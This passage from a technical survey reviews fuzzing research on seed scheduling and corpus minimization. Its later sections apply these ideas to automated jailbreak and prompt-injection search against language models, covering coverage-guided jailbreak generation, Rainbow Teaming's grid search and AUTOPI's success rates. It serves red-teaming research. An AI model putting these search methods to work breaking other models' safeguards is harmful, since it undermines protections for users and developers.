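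On gif2png, the median AFL run had found no crashes after 13 hours, while AFLFast had found nearly 40. After 24 hours, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Individual runs also varied widely. On nm with the empty seed, AFLFast's median was almost three times AFL's, but one AFL run found just over 1,200 crashes and one AFLFast run found around 800. Comparing only those two runs would have wrongly favored AFL.

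### Schedules on FuzzBench

FuzzBench is a Google service that runs different fuzzers on the same set of programs. It scores a fuzzer on each program as a percentage of the best fuzzer's median result, then averages the scores. FuzzBench's *2024-05-22-bases report* (2024) gives AFL and AFLFast the same average rank among six fuzzers, 4.70. AFLFast has the higher coverage score, 32.9 against AFL's 21.5, but the experiment was incomplete, and scores this low suggest missing results. AFL scored 84 in another FuzzBench comparison, in Blackwell and Clark's *PrescientFuzz* (2024).

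Blackwell and Clark ran a cleaner test by changing only the fuzzer's scheduler. Their fuzzer was built from LibAFL, a library of fuzzing components whose default scheduler is based on AFLFast. On FuzzBench, each version had up to 20 runs of 23 hours on each of 23 programs. In the long run, picking seeds at random covered more code than the default scheduler. The median run with random choice was ahead on 13 programs, behind on seven and level on three. Its largest lead was about 10%, on the encryption library mbedtls.

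Random choice beat LibAFL's default scheduler, but this doesn't necessarily count against favouring rare paths. The default scheduler mutates only the favourites, and Blackwell and Clark suspect that this loss of variety slowed it down. Random choice may have done better because it could draw on the whole corpus.

Their own scheduler, PrescientFuzz, uses a map of the program's branches to favour seeds whose execution passes close to code that no input has reached, especially if few other seeds come near that code. PrescientFuzz beat the AFLFast-based scheduler by 1.6 points after two hours and by 1.3 after 23. Its results against random choice were weaker, with a higher median on 12 programs and a lower one on nine.

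Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting american fuzzy lop*, examined AFL's design choices one at a time. For seed order, they compared AFL's queue, which takes the oldest seed first, with newest-first and random order on 25 programs. FuzzBench's *scheduling report* contains the results:

| Order | Bug score | Mean relative code coverage | Distinct bugs in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
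| Oldest first (AFL) | 82.9 | 94.2% | 287 |
| Newest first | 90.3 | 93.3% | 284 |
| Random | 80.6 | 94.6% | 275 |

Each order does best on one measure. Newest-first leads AFL by seven points in the bug score, but about half of that lead comes from one program, an image decompressor called grok, on which the median run found five bugs with newest-first and one with the other orders. On the PDF library poppler, newest-first found 27 distinct bugs across all runs, compared with 43 for AFL's order and 49 for random order. These figures are not enough to choose the best order for a new program.

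Fioraldi and colleagues, who describe AFL's energy formula in *Registered Report*, tested it in the same way. The formula scales a seed's energy by a factor between 0.1 and 3 for its running time and by another between 0.25 and 3 for its coverage. It then adds more for recent discoveries and for seeds many generations removed from the starting ones. In FuzzBench's *score report*, the formula earned a bug score of 90.5, compared with 88.9 for always using the maximum energy, about 81 for always using the minimum, and 93.5 for choosing energy at random. Since one program can shift these averages by three or four points, the random rule's lead may be luck, but the formula shows no clear advantage over it.

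Several other results favour simple schedules. AFL++'s documentation ranks its schedules by effectiveness, without giving measurements, and puts the low constant one first and AFLFast's exponential one second. In the original experiment, the exponential schedule was ahead of the low constant one after 24 hours. *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (2023) reports, from 35 CPU-years of fuzzing, that MMOPT generally found more bugs and achieved higher coverage than the exponential schedule. MMOPT is a variant of the low constant schedule that ignores running time and gives extra weight to the five newest seeds. The paper's own bandit-based scheduler found the most bugs on Magma, a benchmark of programs with known bugs.

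Path counts can also be wrong when several copies of a fuzzer share their seeds, because a copy that imports a seed has no accurate record of how often the others have exercised that seed's path. AFL++'s documentation attributes AFLFast's apparently poor performance in parallel campaigns to this problem.

Entropic's contribution is harder to isolate. LibFuzzer, which uses Entropic by default, scored 91.8 after 23 hours in Blackwell and Clark's comparison, nearly eight points above AFL, but the two fuzzers differ in many other ways. *Effective Seed Scheduling for Fuzzing with Graph Centrality Analysis* (2022) builds its scheduler into both AFL and LibFuzzer and avoids this problem by comparing it with Entropic only inside LibFuzzer. The same caution applies to FOX, which She and colleagues report covered up to 6.6% more code than AFL++ on FuzzBench and up to 26.5% more on a set of complex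 standalone programs. FOX also changes the mutation operators, so these figures overstate the effect of scheduling if the two changes help each other or if the operators produced most of the gain.

### The cost of choosing

A scheduler uses time that the fuzzer could have spent running the target. *RandSet* (2026) describes a scheduler that picks seeds from a randomly reduced corpus. Over ten 24-hour runs on 19 FuzzBench programs, it covered on average 7.0% more transitions than one variant of AFL++ and 5.0% more than another. On curl and harfbuzz, both variants spent at least 90% of their fuzzing time on overhead. RandSet's lead of 7% to 14% on those programs may come partly from running the target more often.

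The gains were also more uneven than the averages suggest. RandSet's median gain over the first variant was 3.0%, and on seven programs it gained less than 1% or did worse. Its 14.6% gain on libpcap was six extra transitions, 48 compared with 42.

After PrescientFuzz recalculates its scores, it waits ten times as long as the calculation took before doing so again, which keeps the overhead below about a tenth of the running time. A jailbreak search runs so few trials per second that it hardly needs such a limit.

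*Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) studies software testing in which attempts are expensive. Investigating one seed with AI agents costs roughly $20 in fees and takes 80 to 100 minutes. The experiment compared three ways of choosing seeds: at random, newest first, and by a diversity rule that picks seeds unlike those already investigated. It ran the comparison first with a $1,000 budget and then with a fixed 100 seeds. Under the dollar budget, the approval rate for the agents' test scenarios was 99.0% with the diversity rule, 90.2% with random choice and 83.2% with newest-first. A higher rate means less overlap with earlier scenarios.

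The diversity rule also cost the least, at $18.80 per seed against $19.50 for random choice and $22.40 for newest-first. For $1,000, it would pay for about 53 seeds, compared with 51 for random choice and 45 for newest-first. The saving over random choice was small, so the diversity rule's main benefit was less repetition. Newest-first came last on every measure, although it had the best bug score in Fioraldi and colleagues' experiment. Approval rates are only an indirect measure of bug-finding, but a rule that compares seeds with each other is attractive for jailbreak search because it can work without a count of paths.

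### Dividing time among many programs

In the experiments above, each campaign had one target, and the scheduler divided effort among seeds. Nikolić and Jain (2024), in *Fuzzing at Scale*, divided effort among programs, which is the closest software equivalent to dividing queries among harmful questions. They had far more programs than their 30 processor cores. Google's OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, gives each program an equal share of computing time. Nikolić and Jain asked whether an unequal division would do better.

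One study tested three bandit schedulers against a baseline that gave every program equal time. All three are based on the assumption that a program that has recently yielded a lot of new coverage will continue to do so.

- The simple bandit usually runs the program with the most coverage per unit of time so far. In a small share of its choices, it picks a program at random.
- The discounted bandit gives less weight to old results, because new coverage becomes scarcer as a campaign goes on. It multiplies each result by a factor γ for every period that has passed. With γ at 0.9, a result from ten periods ago has 35% of its original weight.
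- Boian, the final version, cycles γ through 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. It also raises the share of random choices from 1% to 75% during the campaign, since past coverage predicts less and less once only hard branches remain.

Nikolić and Jain ran AFL++ on 1,000 Ubuntu programs for an average of 15 minutes each, and on 345 OSS-Fuzz programs for an average of an hour each. They measured total coverage across all programs and a "vote", the percentage of programs on which a scheduler beat an equal-time schedule minus the percentage on which it lost.

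| Scheduler | Total coverage, Ubuntu | Total coverage, OSS-Fuzz | Vote, Ubuntu | Vote, OSS-Fuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple bandit | +15% | +11% | −47 | −17 |
| Discounted bandit | +19% | +9% | −19 | −3 |
| Boian | +29% | +10% | +8 | +9 |

The simple bandit raised total coverage by concentrating on productive programs, but most of the others did worse than they would have with equal time. Boian improved both measures, though its vote was only slightly positive. On the Ubuntu programs, Boian gave some targets two minutes and others nearly two and a half hours.

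Scheduling mattered about as much as the choice of fuzzer. With equal time for each program, replacing AFL with the more advanced AFL++ raised total coverage by 14% on the Ubuntu programs and 11% on OSS-Fuzz. Keeping AFL but switching the schedule to Boian raised it by 41% on Ubuntu and 10% on OSS-Fuzz. Nikolić and Jain ran each experiment only once, arguing that the large number of programs evens out chance differences. This argument is reasonable for the 29% gain on 1,000 programs, but weaker for a difference of 8 or 9 points, especially when a few highly productive programs can dominate the total.

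For a jailbreak search, the vote is the more relevant measure, because a hundred jailbreaks for one easy question raise the attack success rate no more than one does. A bandit that rewarded past successes would have the simple bandit's flaw in a worse form, since it would return to questions it had already solved. Stopping work on a question after its first success avoids this. But the unsolved questions all have a record of zero, so Boian's method has no basis for choosing among them unless the search can measure partial progress.

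### Large savings in time, small gains in coverage

The sevenfold speed-up in the first AFLFast experiment is a difference in time, while the one-point differences on FuzzBench are differences in final coverage. Coverage grows quickly, then levels off, so a scheduler can reach a given level hours sooner and still finish only slightly ahead. In Blackwell and Clark's experiment on the image library stb, for example, PrescientFuzz reached about 2,070 transitions within 15 minutes, while the other schedulers needed more than two hours. At the end of the campaign, its median was 2,197 against 2,187 for random choice, a lead of half a percent.

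In a day-long campaign against a single target, a better seed schedule typically increases coverage by a few percent on average, with gains above 10% on some programs and none on many others. Whether AFLFast beat AFL depended on the starting seed, the running time and the program, and random choice was hard to beat in several comparisons. Dividing time among many programs produced larger gains in total coverage, about 10% to 30%, because some programs still had plenty of easily reached code left while others had almost none.

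A good schedule should help most early in a search, and a jailbreak campaign of 500 queries ends early. However, PrescientFuzz started fast on stb because it used information about which code remained unreached, and a search that gets only refusals has no equivalent information. The low constant schedule does not use such information, and it also started fast in the original AFLFast experiment. Spreading a few attempts over many seeds is therefore a sensible default for a search without a useful measure of progress. A more elaborate schedule should beat random choice over repeated runs before anyone adopts it.

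## Experiments on starting seeds and corpus minimization in software

On nm, changing the starting seed affected the number of crashes far more than changing the fuzzer did. Testers can also change the seed without modifying the fuzzer or the target.

Testers and their tools choose seeds at three points. Before the campaign, the tester decides whether to collect no files, one valid file, or thousands. If there are thousands, the tester can then run a minimization tool once to discard the redundant ones. During the campaign the corpus grows again, and the fuzzer can repeatedly select a smaller working subset from it. A one-time minimization can reasonably take half an hour, but a step that the fuzzer repeats whenever it picks a seed must be much faster.

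Li, Zeng and colleagues write in *Improving Seed Quality with Historical Fuzzing Results* that most collected seed files come from the target's developers or from the Internet. They use earlier fuzzing campaigns as a further source.

### Minimization as set cover

Suppose a tester runs the target once on every collected file and records which code transitions each file exercises. Minimization means finding the smallest group of files that together exercise every transition in the record. Computer scientists know this as the set-cover problem. It is NP-hard, so nobody has an algorithm that solves every large case quickly, and most tools use a greedy approximation:

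1. Pick the file that exercises the most transitions not yet covered.
2. Mark those transitions as covered.
3. Repeat until no transition is left.

A collection of five files and six transitions is enough to show where this goes wrong:

| File | Size | Transitions exercised |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 KB | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 40 KB | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 5 KB | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| D | 1 KB | 1, 2 |
| E | 1 KB | 5, 6 |

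The greedy algorithm starts with C, which exercises four transitions and leaves only 1 and 6 uncovered. A and D would each add transition 1, and B and E would each add transition 6. If ties go to the file listed first, the algorithm takes A and then B and ends with three files, although A and B alone cover all six transitions.

The greedy algorithm picks at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m times as many files as the smallest set that covers the same transitions, where m is the number of transitions. For six transitions the factor is 2.45, so when two files are enough, the algorithm picks at most four.

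Elimination can minimize some collections exactly. *Corpus Distillation for Effective Fuzzing* (Herrera, Friedlander and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that removes files and transitions by fixed rules and guesses only when no rule applies. In the paper's example, file D exercises nothing that A doesn't, and E exercises nothing that B doesn't, so D and E can be removed. A is then the only file left with transition 1, and B the only one with transition 6, so both must stay. Together they cover all the transitions.

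The set with the fewest files doesn't always have the fewest bytes. A and B add up to 80 KB, while C, D and E cover the same transitions in 7 KB. A fuzzer often does better with the small files, because it can read and run them faster.

### Three minimization tools

*Seed Selection for Successful Fuzzing* (Herrera, Gunadi and colleagues, 2021) compared three tools. MinSet uses the greedy algorithm above and ignores file size. AFL's afl-cmin is also greedy, but it prefers small files and treats different hit-count buckets for a transition as separate things to cover. OptiMin, which Herrera and colleagues wrote, finds the exact minimum by giving a solver hard and soft constraints. The solver must satisfy every hard constraint, such as "keep A or D" for transition 1 and "keep B or E" for transition 6. The soft constraints are "leave out A", "leave out B" and so on, and the solver satisfies as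 many of these as it can, or the most valuable combination if the files have weights.

To get realistic collections, Herrera and colleagues crawled the web and other sources for files in 14 formats. They gathered 2.9 million files and had about a million left after removing duplicates and files over 300 KB. Most of these were redundant. For the document library poppler, afl-cmin kept 2,273 of 99,986 PDF files, while MinSet kept 237 and OptiMin kept 222. For a PHP component that reads the metadata in photographs, every tool reduced 120,000 JPEG files to two, because few of the photographs differed in their metadata.

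OptiMin computes the exact minimum, but MinSet's corpora were on average only five files larger, and 37 files larger in the worst case. The definition of coverage affected corpus size much more. Because afl-cmin distinguishes hit counts, its corpora were on average eight times the size of MinSet's. Excluding the time to run the target on each file, OptiMin took 141 seconds on average and afl-cmin took 25 minutes, but afl-cmin is a shell script and OptiMin's solver is compiled C++.

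### Do smaller corpora find more bugs?

Rebert, Cha and colleagues (2014), in *Optimizing Seed Selection for Fuzzing*, tested six seed selection algorithms over more than 650 CPU-days and found 240 bugs in 8 applications. They concluded that the choice of algorithm could greatly increase the number of bugs found, and that the selection method in Peach, an existing fuzzer, might do no better than picking seeds at random.

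Herrera and colleagues report that Peach's algorithm found the most bugs in those experiments, even though it computes neither the smallest cover nor any proven approximation to it. MinSet shrank the corpus the most. If both accounts are right, random selection can sometimes match the algorithm with the highest bug count, and the smallest corpus doesn't necessarily find the most bugs.

Rebert and colleagues used a black-box fuzzer, which depends heavily on its starting files because it never adds its own discoveries to the corpus. A coverage-guided fuzzer can make up for some of what the files lack, so Herrera and colleagues repeated the comparison with AFL and AFL++, using more than 33 CPU-years, nearly twenty times as much computing. They compared six kinds of starting corpus: the full collection, an "empty" seed, the files supplied with the benchmark, and the output of each of the three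 tools. For eight of the formats, the "empty" seed was a tiny handmade file with just enough bytes to pass the target's header checks. They ran each combination thirty times, for 18 hours each time.

The fuzzers found 26 bugs in Magma, 15 in Google's Fuzzer Test Suite and 33 in six widely used programs. The paper gives the total as 78, but these figures add up to 74. Six of the 15 in the Fuzzer Test Suite are also just places in the code that the fuzzer has to reach, which leaves 68 real bugs. For the two benchmarks, the next table counts each real bug that AFL or AFL++ found in at least one run:

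| Starting corpus | Magma (26 bugs) | Fuzzer Test Suite (9 bugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied with the benchmark | 21 | 3 of 3 (no files supplied for the other 6) |
| MinSet | 20 | 8 |
| afl-cmin | 18 | 9 |
| OptiMin, smallest total size | 18 | 8 |
| OptiMin, also favouring high hit counts | 17 | 8 |
| Full collection | 15 | 5 |
| Empty seed | 14 | 7 |

The minimized corpora beat both the full collection and the empty seed on each benchmark. The order among the minimized corpora means little, because several of the bugs that separate them turned up in very few runs, and Herrera and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage for any tool. The supplied files lead on Magma partly because they happen to include images that PHP's developers had saved as tests for three of the known bugs. Only the supplied files led to two of those three bugs, and without these two their total drops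 to 19.

The full collection failed mainly because it was too big for the time available. With it, AFL ran the image compressor guetzli only 0.84 times a second. At that speed, AFL could do about 54,000 runs in 18 hours, too few to try each of the collection's 120,000 files once, so it never started mutating them. With a minimized corpus, it did two to five runs a second and found the bug. A jailbreak search limited to 500 queries would have the same problem with a pool of a thousand templates.

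Minimization can also make a fuzzer miss bugs. AFL found one bug in the XML library libxml2 after about nine hours on average when it started from the full collection. It also found the bug from the supplied files, but never from any of the minimized corpora. Two files can exercise the same transitions with different data, and a tool that selects files only by their transitions may discard the one whose data could have led to the bug. Herrera and colleagues therefore compare minimization to lossy compression.

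How much a better corpus helps also depends on the fuzzer. In a smaller test on readelf, which displays the contents of compiled programs, AFLFast covered less than 1% of the code when it started from a string of printable characters and about 38% when it started from one valid program file. A corpus of 366 files, which afl-cmin had selected from 104,737, hardly increased AFLFast's coverage further, but it raised AFL++'s coverage to about 60%. AFL++ had no such advantage on Magma, where it and AFL reached similar coverage from the afl-cmin corpora.

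### Why the empty seed won on FFmpeg

Klees and colleagues got what looks like the opposite result on the video program FFmpeg. AFL found a median of 382.5 crashes starting from an empty file but only 102 starting from one valid video, which they made from random frames and generated sound. With the smallest real video they tried from FFmpeg's sample collection, AFL found fewer than five crashes. The empty file led to more crashes than any set of valid videos they tried, the largest of which had nine files.

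The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Klees and colleagues counted crashes with distinct coverage, and one bug can produce hundreds of such crashes. They traced crashes back to their causes only on cxxfilt, so the 382.5 crashes on FFmpeg could come from fewer bugs than the 102 crashes did. Herrera and colleagues counted bugs, after sorting the crashes in their six widely used programs by hand.

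The same weakness affects another FFmpeg result. With coverage feedback switched off, the ranking of the seeds reversed. AFL found no crashes from the empty file and a median of 5,000 from the generated video. The reversal makes sense, since a fuzzer without feedback cannot build a video from nothing. But AFL also needs coverage to filter out duplicate crashes, and a median of exactly 5,000 looks more like a limit on saved crashes than a count of different ones.

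The seeds also differed, because the minimized corpora preserved the coverage of thousands of files, while nobody had chosen the nine videos for their coverage. The gap between the generated video and the smallest real one, a factor of more than 20, is much larger than the gap between the generated video and the empty file. A comparison between "empty" and "one valid file" therefore depends mostly on which valid file the tester picked. Herrera and colleagues advise against ever evaluating a fuzzer with a single seed.

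Herrera and colleagues saw the same pattern as on FFmpeg when they fuzzed SoX, a program that converts audio files, where the empty seed found the most bugs and found them soonest. Across all their targets, the empty seed found 41 bugs and was the fastest, or tied for fastest, on 21 of them. Yet it covered on average half as much code as the other corpora. On poppler, it covered about 1.5% of the code, compared with about 41% for the minimized corpora.

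A bug in the image library libtiff suggests how this can happen. The library loops forever when a file's list of image directories points back to itself. AFL found the bug in 11 of 30 runs from the empty seed, in none from the full collection or the MinSet corpus, and in one from each of the other starting corpora. Herrera and colleagues suspect that mutating a valid file tends to break its existing list, so the library rejects the file. From an empty seed, AFL has to build a list from scratch, and it sometimes builds a circular one.

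These results fit together fairly well. Starting from an empty seed works well for finding shallow bugs, which are in code that a fuzzer can reach without a well-formed file. FFmpeg and SoX probably had many of these bugs. A minimized corpus helps the fuzzer reach code that it would rarely reach from an empty seed. Herrera and colleagues recommend using the minimized corpus for the main campaign and, where possible, running an additional campaign from the empty seed to find the shallow bugs.

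### Reducing the corpus during a campaign

Over a long campaign, a minimized corpus can grow from hundreds of seeds to tens of thousands. Many of them become redundant, because a seed that AFL saves for one new transition usually exercises many old ones too, and may cover everything that an earlier seed covered. The promising seeds become hard to find among the rest. *RandSet* calls this problem seed explosion.

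AFL tries to deal with this by choosing a subset of seeds as favourites. It goes through the transitions in order, and for each one the subset doesn't cover yet, it adds the smallest and fastest seed that covers it. In the five-file example, assuming that smaller files also run faster, it would add D for transition 1, C for transition 3 and E for transition 6. This takes little compute, but it always selects the same favourites from the same corpus, so a fuzzer that relies on them keeps mutating the same few files when a campaign stops finding new seeds.

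RandSet makes the subset random by shuffling the corpus, then going through it once and keeping each seed that covers something earlier seeds did not. On the example, the order A, B, C, D, E gives two files, while D, E, A, B, C gives four. A single pass may not give the smallest subset, but it is fast enough for the fuzzer to draw a new subset each time it picks a seed. The fuzzer then mutates the newest seed in that subset.

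RandSet also has less to cover because it ignores transitions and covers only frontier nodes, which are blocks of code that some input has reached and that lead directly to at least one block no input has reached. It therefore drops seeds that matter only for fully explored code. After 24 hours, its random subsets averaged 5.99% of the corpus on 19 FuzzBench programs and 4.03% on 15 larger standalone programs.

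On the same two groups of programs, afl-cmin kept 43% and 47% of the corpus, although it had kept only about 2% of the PDF files that Herrera and colleagues collected for poppler. A downloaded collection can contain thousands of near-identical PDFs, whereas a fuzzer adds a seed to its corpus only if the seed does something new, and afl-cmin counts a new hit-count bucket as new behavior.

RandSet increased AFL++'s coverage by an average of 16.58% on the standalone programs but only 3.57% on FuzzBench. According to *RandSet*, the gains differ because the standalone programs are larger and slower, so a poor choice of seed wastes more of the campaign, while many FuzzBench programs are small and leave little room for improvement. A few programs also account for much of both averages. Coverage of exiv2, a tool for image metadata, more than doubled, which accounts for about half of the standalone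 average, but AFL++'s results on exiv2 varied greatly from run to run. On FuzzBench, the largest gains were about 35% on an XML library and 20% on an image library, while the median gain was about 1.3%.

AFL++ also triggered more bugs with RandSet than without it. Over five runs on Magma, it triggered 48 bugs with RandSet and 41 without. These totals add up results from separate test programs, some of which use the same library, so they may count the same bug more than once. On the FuzzBench and standalone programs, it triggered 21 bugs with RandSet and 20 without.

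### Why AFL++ ignores its own subset

AFL++ still computes AFL's subset of favourite seeds, but it seldom uses that subset to pick a seed. In one-hour campaigns, it used weighted random sampling from the whole corpus for 98.39% of its choices on FuzzBench programs and 89.84% on standalone programs.

The cause is in AFL++'s code, which goes back to the subset only if the fuzzer has recently found a smaller or faster seed for some transition. Such finds become scarce as coverage levels off. Even when AFL++ selects a favourite, it may skip the seed because it hasn't yet calculated the performance score it needs.

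*RandSet* treats this as a fault because it leaves AFL++ choosing from a huge corpus. But its experiments suggest that ignoring the favourites usually helps. A version of AFL++ that could pick only from the favourites achieved lower coverage than ordinary AFL++ on 16 of the 19 FuzzBench programs. Similarly, Blackwell and Clark found that random choice from the whole corpus beat a scheduler that mutated only the favourites.

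Selecting the favourites took about 1% of the fuzzing time on FuzzBench, roughly the same as selecting RandSet's random subsets, yet RandSet covered 9.55% more code, so selection time can't explain the favourites' weaker results. Selection time matters more in the comparison with MinSet's greedy algorithm, which used 56% of the fuzzing time on average when run throughout the campaign, because it rescans the whole corpus for every seed it adds.

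RandSet differs from the favourites mainly in drawing its subsets at random and covering frontier nodes instead of transitions. One-hour trials tested each change by removing it. The complete version covered 3.96% more code than a version with greedy selection, and 1.94% more than a version that covered transitions. The greedy version was slower as well as less varied, so the 3.96% can't all be credited to variety. But a fixed subset did badly even when it took almost no time to compute, so variety is the likelier reason for most of the gain. A search without a coverage measure can still vary its choices, because picking at random requires no information about the target.

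## Studies of what could replace code coverage in a language model

A fuzzer can use coverage to identify "baof" as closer than "good" to crashing the "bad!" program. Rarity-based schedules and corpus minimization also depend on coverage, so a jailbreak search needs a replacement for it before it can use either technique.

A useful replacement for code coverage must be a measure that varies among refused prompts, since the judge already identifies successful ones. Mutants of prompts chosen using this measure should also succeed more often than mutants of other prompts, for the same effort. The number of commas in a prompt meets the first requirement, but a search that collected prompts with unusual numbers of commas would probably find few extra jailbreaks.

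### Coverage of the inference program

AFL could instrument the program that runs a language model, but a refusal and a jailbreak would run through the same code. The program does the same matrix multiplications whatever the prompt says, because what the model has learned is stored in the numbers being multiplied. The main difference is how many times the program repeats the loop that produces one token at a time. AFL's counts would separate very short responses from longer ones, but would put every response of 128 tokens or more in the top bucket.

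*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage and compared it, on the same ten inputs, with the share of Python lines executed. It concluded that neuron coverage was a much better measure of how thoroughly the inputs tested a network. *TensorFuzz* (2018), an early coverage-guided fuzzer for neural networks, also starts from the observation that ordinary coverage methods don't carry over directly to them.

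### Neuron coverage

Each neuron in a network computes one number, its activation. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold t on at least one test input:

NC = (neurons with activation above t on at least one input) / (all neurons)

Coverage depends heavily on the threshold t. In one six-neuron example, it is 67% when t is 0 and 17% when t is 0.75.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether raising neuron coverage helps to find failures. They modified two standard attacks, which alter an image slightly until a network gives a wrong output, by adding a term that favors activating neurons more evenly. They ran the attacks on six image classifiers and two networks that steer cars, producing 2,095 test suites. Of 64 correlations between neuron coverage and attack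 success, only two were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. The attacks succeeded 65% of the time on average when the added term had no weight, and 35% when it had the highest weight.

Part of that fall is automatic, because optimizing an attack for two goals sacrifices some of one for the other. The experiment is also stronger evidence against optimizing for neuron coverage than against using it to decide which seeds to keep, as AFL does with code coverage.

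In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) tested five coverage criteria on four language models. They started with 1,500 everyday questions and measured how much coverage grew when they added 500 more prompts. Under a good criterion, coverage should grow little when the added prompts paraphrase questions already in the set, and more when they are jailbreak prompts. The table gives averages over the four models, measured in the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another.

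| Criterion | What it measures | Growth from paraphrases | Growth from jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Neurons above a threshold | 3.2% | 15.2% |
| Top-k neuron coverage | Neurons among the ten most active in their layer | 7.5% | 17.4% |
| Top-k neuron patterns | Distinct combinations of each layer's most active neuron | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| Cluster coverage | Groups of similar activations | 24.1% | 45.9% |
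| Neural coverage (NLC) | How much activations vary, separately and together | 2.8% | 44.0% |

Adding 500 prompts to 1,500 makes the set 33% larger. Top-k patterns also grew by 33%, which means almost every paraphrase counted as new, so a search guided by these patterns would collect new wordings.

Plain neuron coverage did better, but jailbreak prompts differ from everyday questions in subject and format as well as in effect. Two of the four models had no safety training and so had little refusal behaviour to overcome, yet jailbreak prompts raised neuron coverage on them too. On one of them, Pythia-12B, coverage grew by 24%, more than on either safety-trained model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the prompts' unusual templates and instructions may be part of the reason. A better test for a search would compare jailbreak prompts that worked with similar ones that failed.

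Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, ran a test of this kind on misclassification and text-generation errors. They made small edits to 5,000 texts, such as misspelling a word, and compared the edits that caused an error with those that did not. Both kinds raised coverage, but the edits that caused errors raised it by only about 0.3 percentage points more on average. Nearly all the increase came from the text being new. The coverage criteria were a better measure of variety. In 26 of 33 classification settings, they ranked varied texts above two sets of near-copies in the expected order.

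### Searches guided by neuron coverage

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search. Each version of the search started from 1,000 texts and made 10,000 mutants with the same operators. Like AFL, the guided versions kept mutants that caused no failure but raised coverage. Boundary coverage counts neurons pushed above or below their normal range, and strong activation coverage counts only those pushed above it.

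| Search | Misclassified mutants out of 10,000 | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,589 | Not given |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

Neuron coverage alone found 15 more failures than random search, which could easily be chance. All three criteria together found 29% more, but each search tested the same number of mutants rather than running for the same amount of time. Random search would need about 2,900 extra mutants to find as many failures. If the 265 seconds are extra time, as the paper's discussion of overhead implies, random search could test those mutants in that time at 11 a second, which a text classifier on a modern graphics processor can probably do easily.

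Zhou and colleagues used neuron coverage to guide a search for jailbreaks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. GPT-4 started from five jailbreak prompts and wrote ten new versions of each per round for five rounds. The guided search continued from the version that raised neuron coverage most, while a comparison search continued from a random version. The guided search found 32 jailbreaks in 250 prompts, and the random search found 12 in the same number.

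Coverage cannot explain the whole difference. It only affects which version the search rewrites next, so it had no influence on the first round, where the guided search already led by 6 to 2. The guided search also had a large lead over the other four rounds, 26 to 10, but each search followed only five lines of descent, and one lucky early choice could produce many of the later successes. Zhou and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

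Zhou and colleagues found that neuron coverage separated jailbreak prompts from paraphrases best at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to respond. Testers who can read the model's activations could therefore discard unpromising prompts during a search without generating full responses.

### Grids of behaviour categories

Testers who see only text can define categories by hand. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, use a grid with ten risk categories, such as criminal planning, and ten attack styles, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt, and the search improves them as follows:

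1. Pick a prompt at random and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts work poorly.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the new cell.
3. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the original.
4. Send it to the target, and have a judge compare the response with the one that the cell's current prompt produced.
5. Keep whichever prompt led to the more unsafe response.

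The method builds on MAP-Elites, an evolutionary search algorithm. According to *RainbowPlus* (2025), the original version adds a new solution to the grid if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the one already there. A cell can therefore hold a prompt that has never succeeded, so the search can build on intermediate prompts that GPTFuzzer lacks.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe responses from Llama 2-chat 7B. This figure is a share of the prompts found, so it isn't comparable with an attack success rate over a fixed list of questions. The search did worse when it wrote every prompt from scratch or when it mutated prompts only within their own cells. In a related search for trivia questions that a model answers wrongly, reusing earlier questions filled 97% of the grid, compared with 90% when writing each one from scratch. These comparisons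 show that reusing prompts helps, but not that a grid beats an ordinary pool of prompts with random selection.

A full grid may also contain fewer different failures than it has cells. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the similarity check in step 3, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the search reused the same effective prompts across many cells. Self-BLEU, which measures overlap in the prompts' wording, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search picks the cell before it writes the prompt and uses no classifier to check that the prompt belongs there. The similarity check varies the wording, but differently worded prompts can still exploit the same weakness.

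Later work addresses variety in other ways. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) aims to generate diverse attackers. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a single harmfulness score can keep selecting one family of attacks. It groups prompts by the similarity of their text instead of using a grid, which avoids choosing categories in advance but makes wording the only measure of difference. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) tracks the distribution of attacks alongside their success rate.

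### Breadth against success rate

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, compared a search guided by categories with one that kept reworking a single seed. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. Their list has 34 techniques, divided into 132 sub-techniques. In each of about 950 scenarios, both searches made up to 529 attempts and stopped at the first success.

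| Search | Scenarios with a success | Techniques that succeeded at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Rework one strong seed | 67.0% | 20 of 34 |
| Try every sub-technique, then rework the failures | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |

The strong seed gave a higher success rate but less variety, and all 20 of its techniques had appeared by attempt 100. With a weak seed, the advantage disappeared. On a second benchmark of 41 scenarios, the seed alone broke none, reworking it broke 12, and the broad search broke 14. Damianakis and Psounis also cite ASPIRE, another automated attack system, whose exploit-only search had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 unique vulnerabilities, while its explore-only search had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81.

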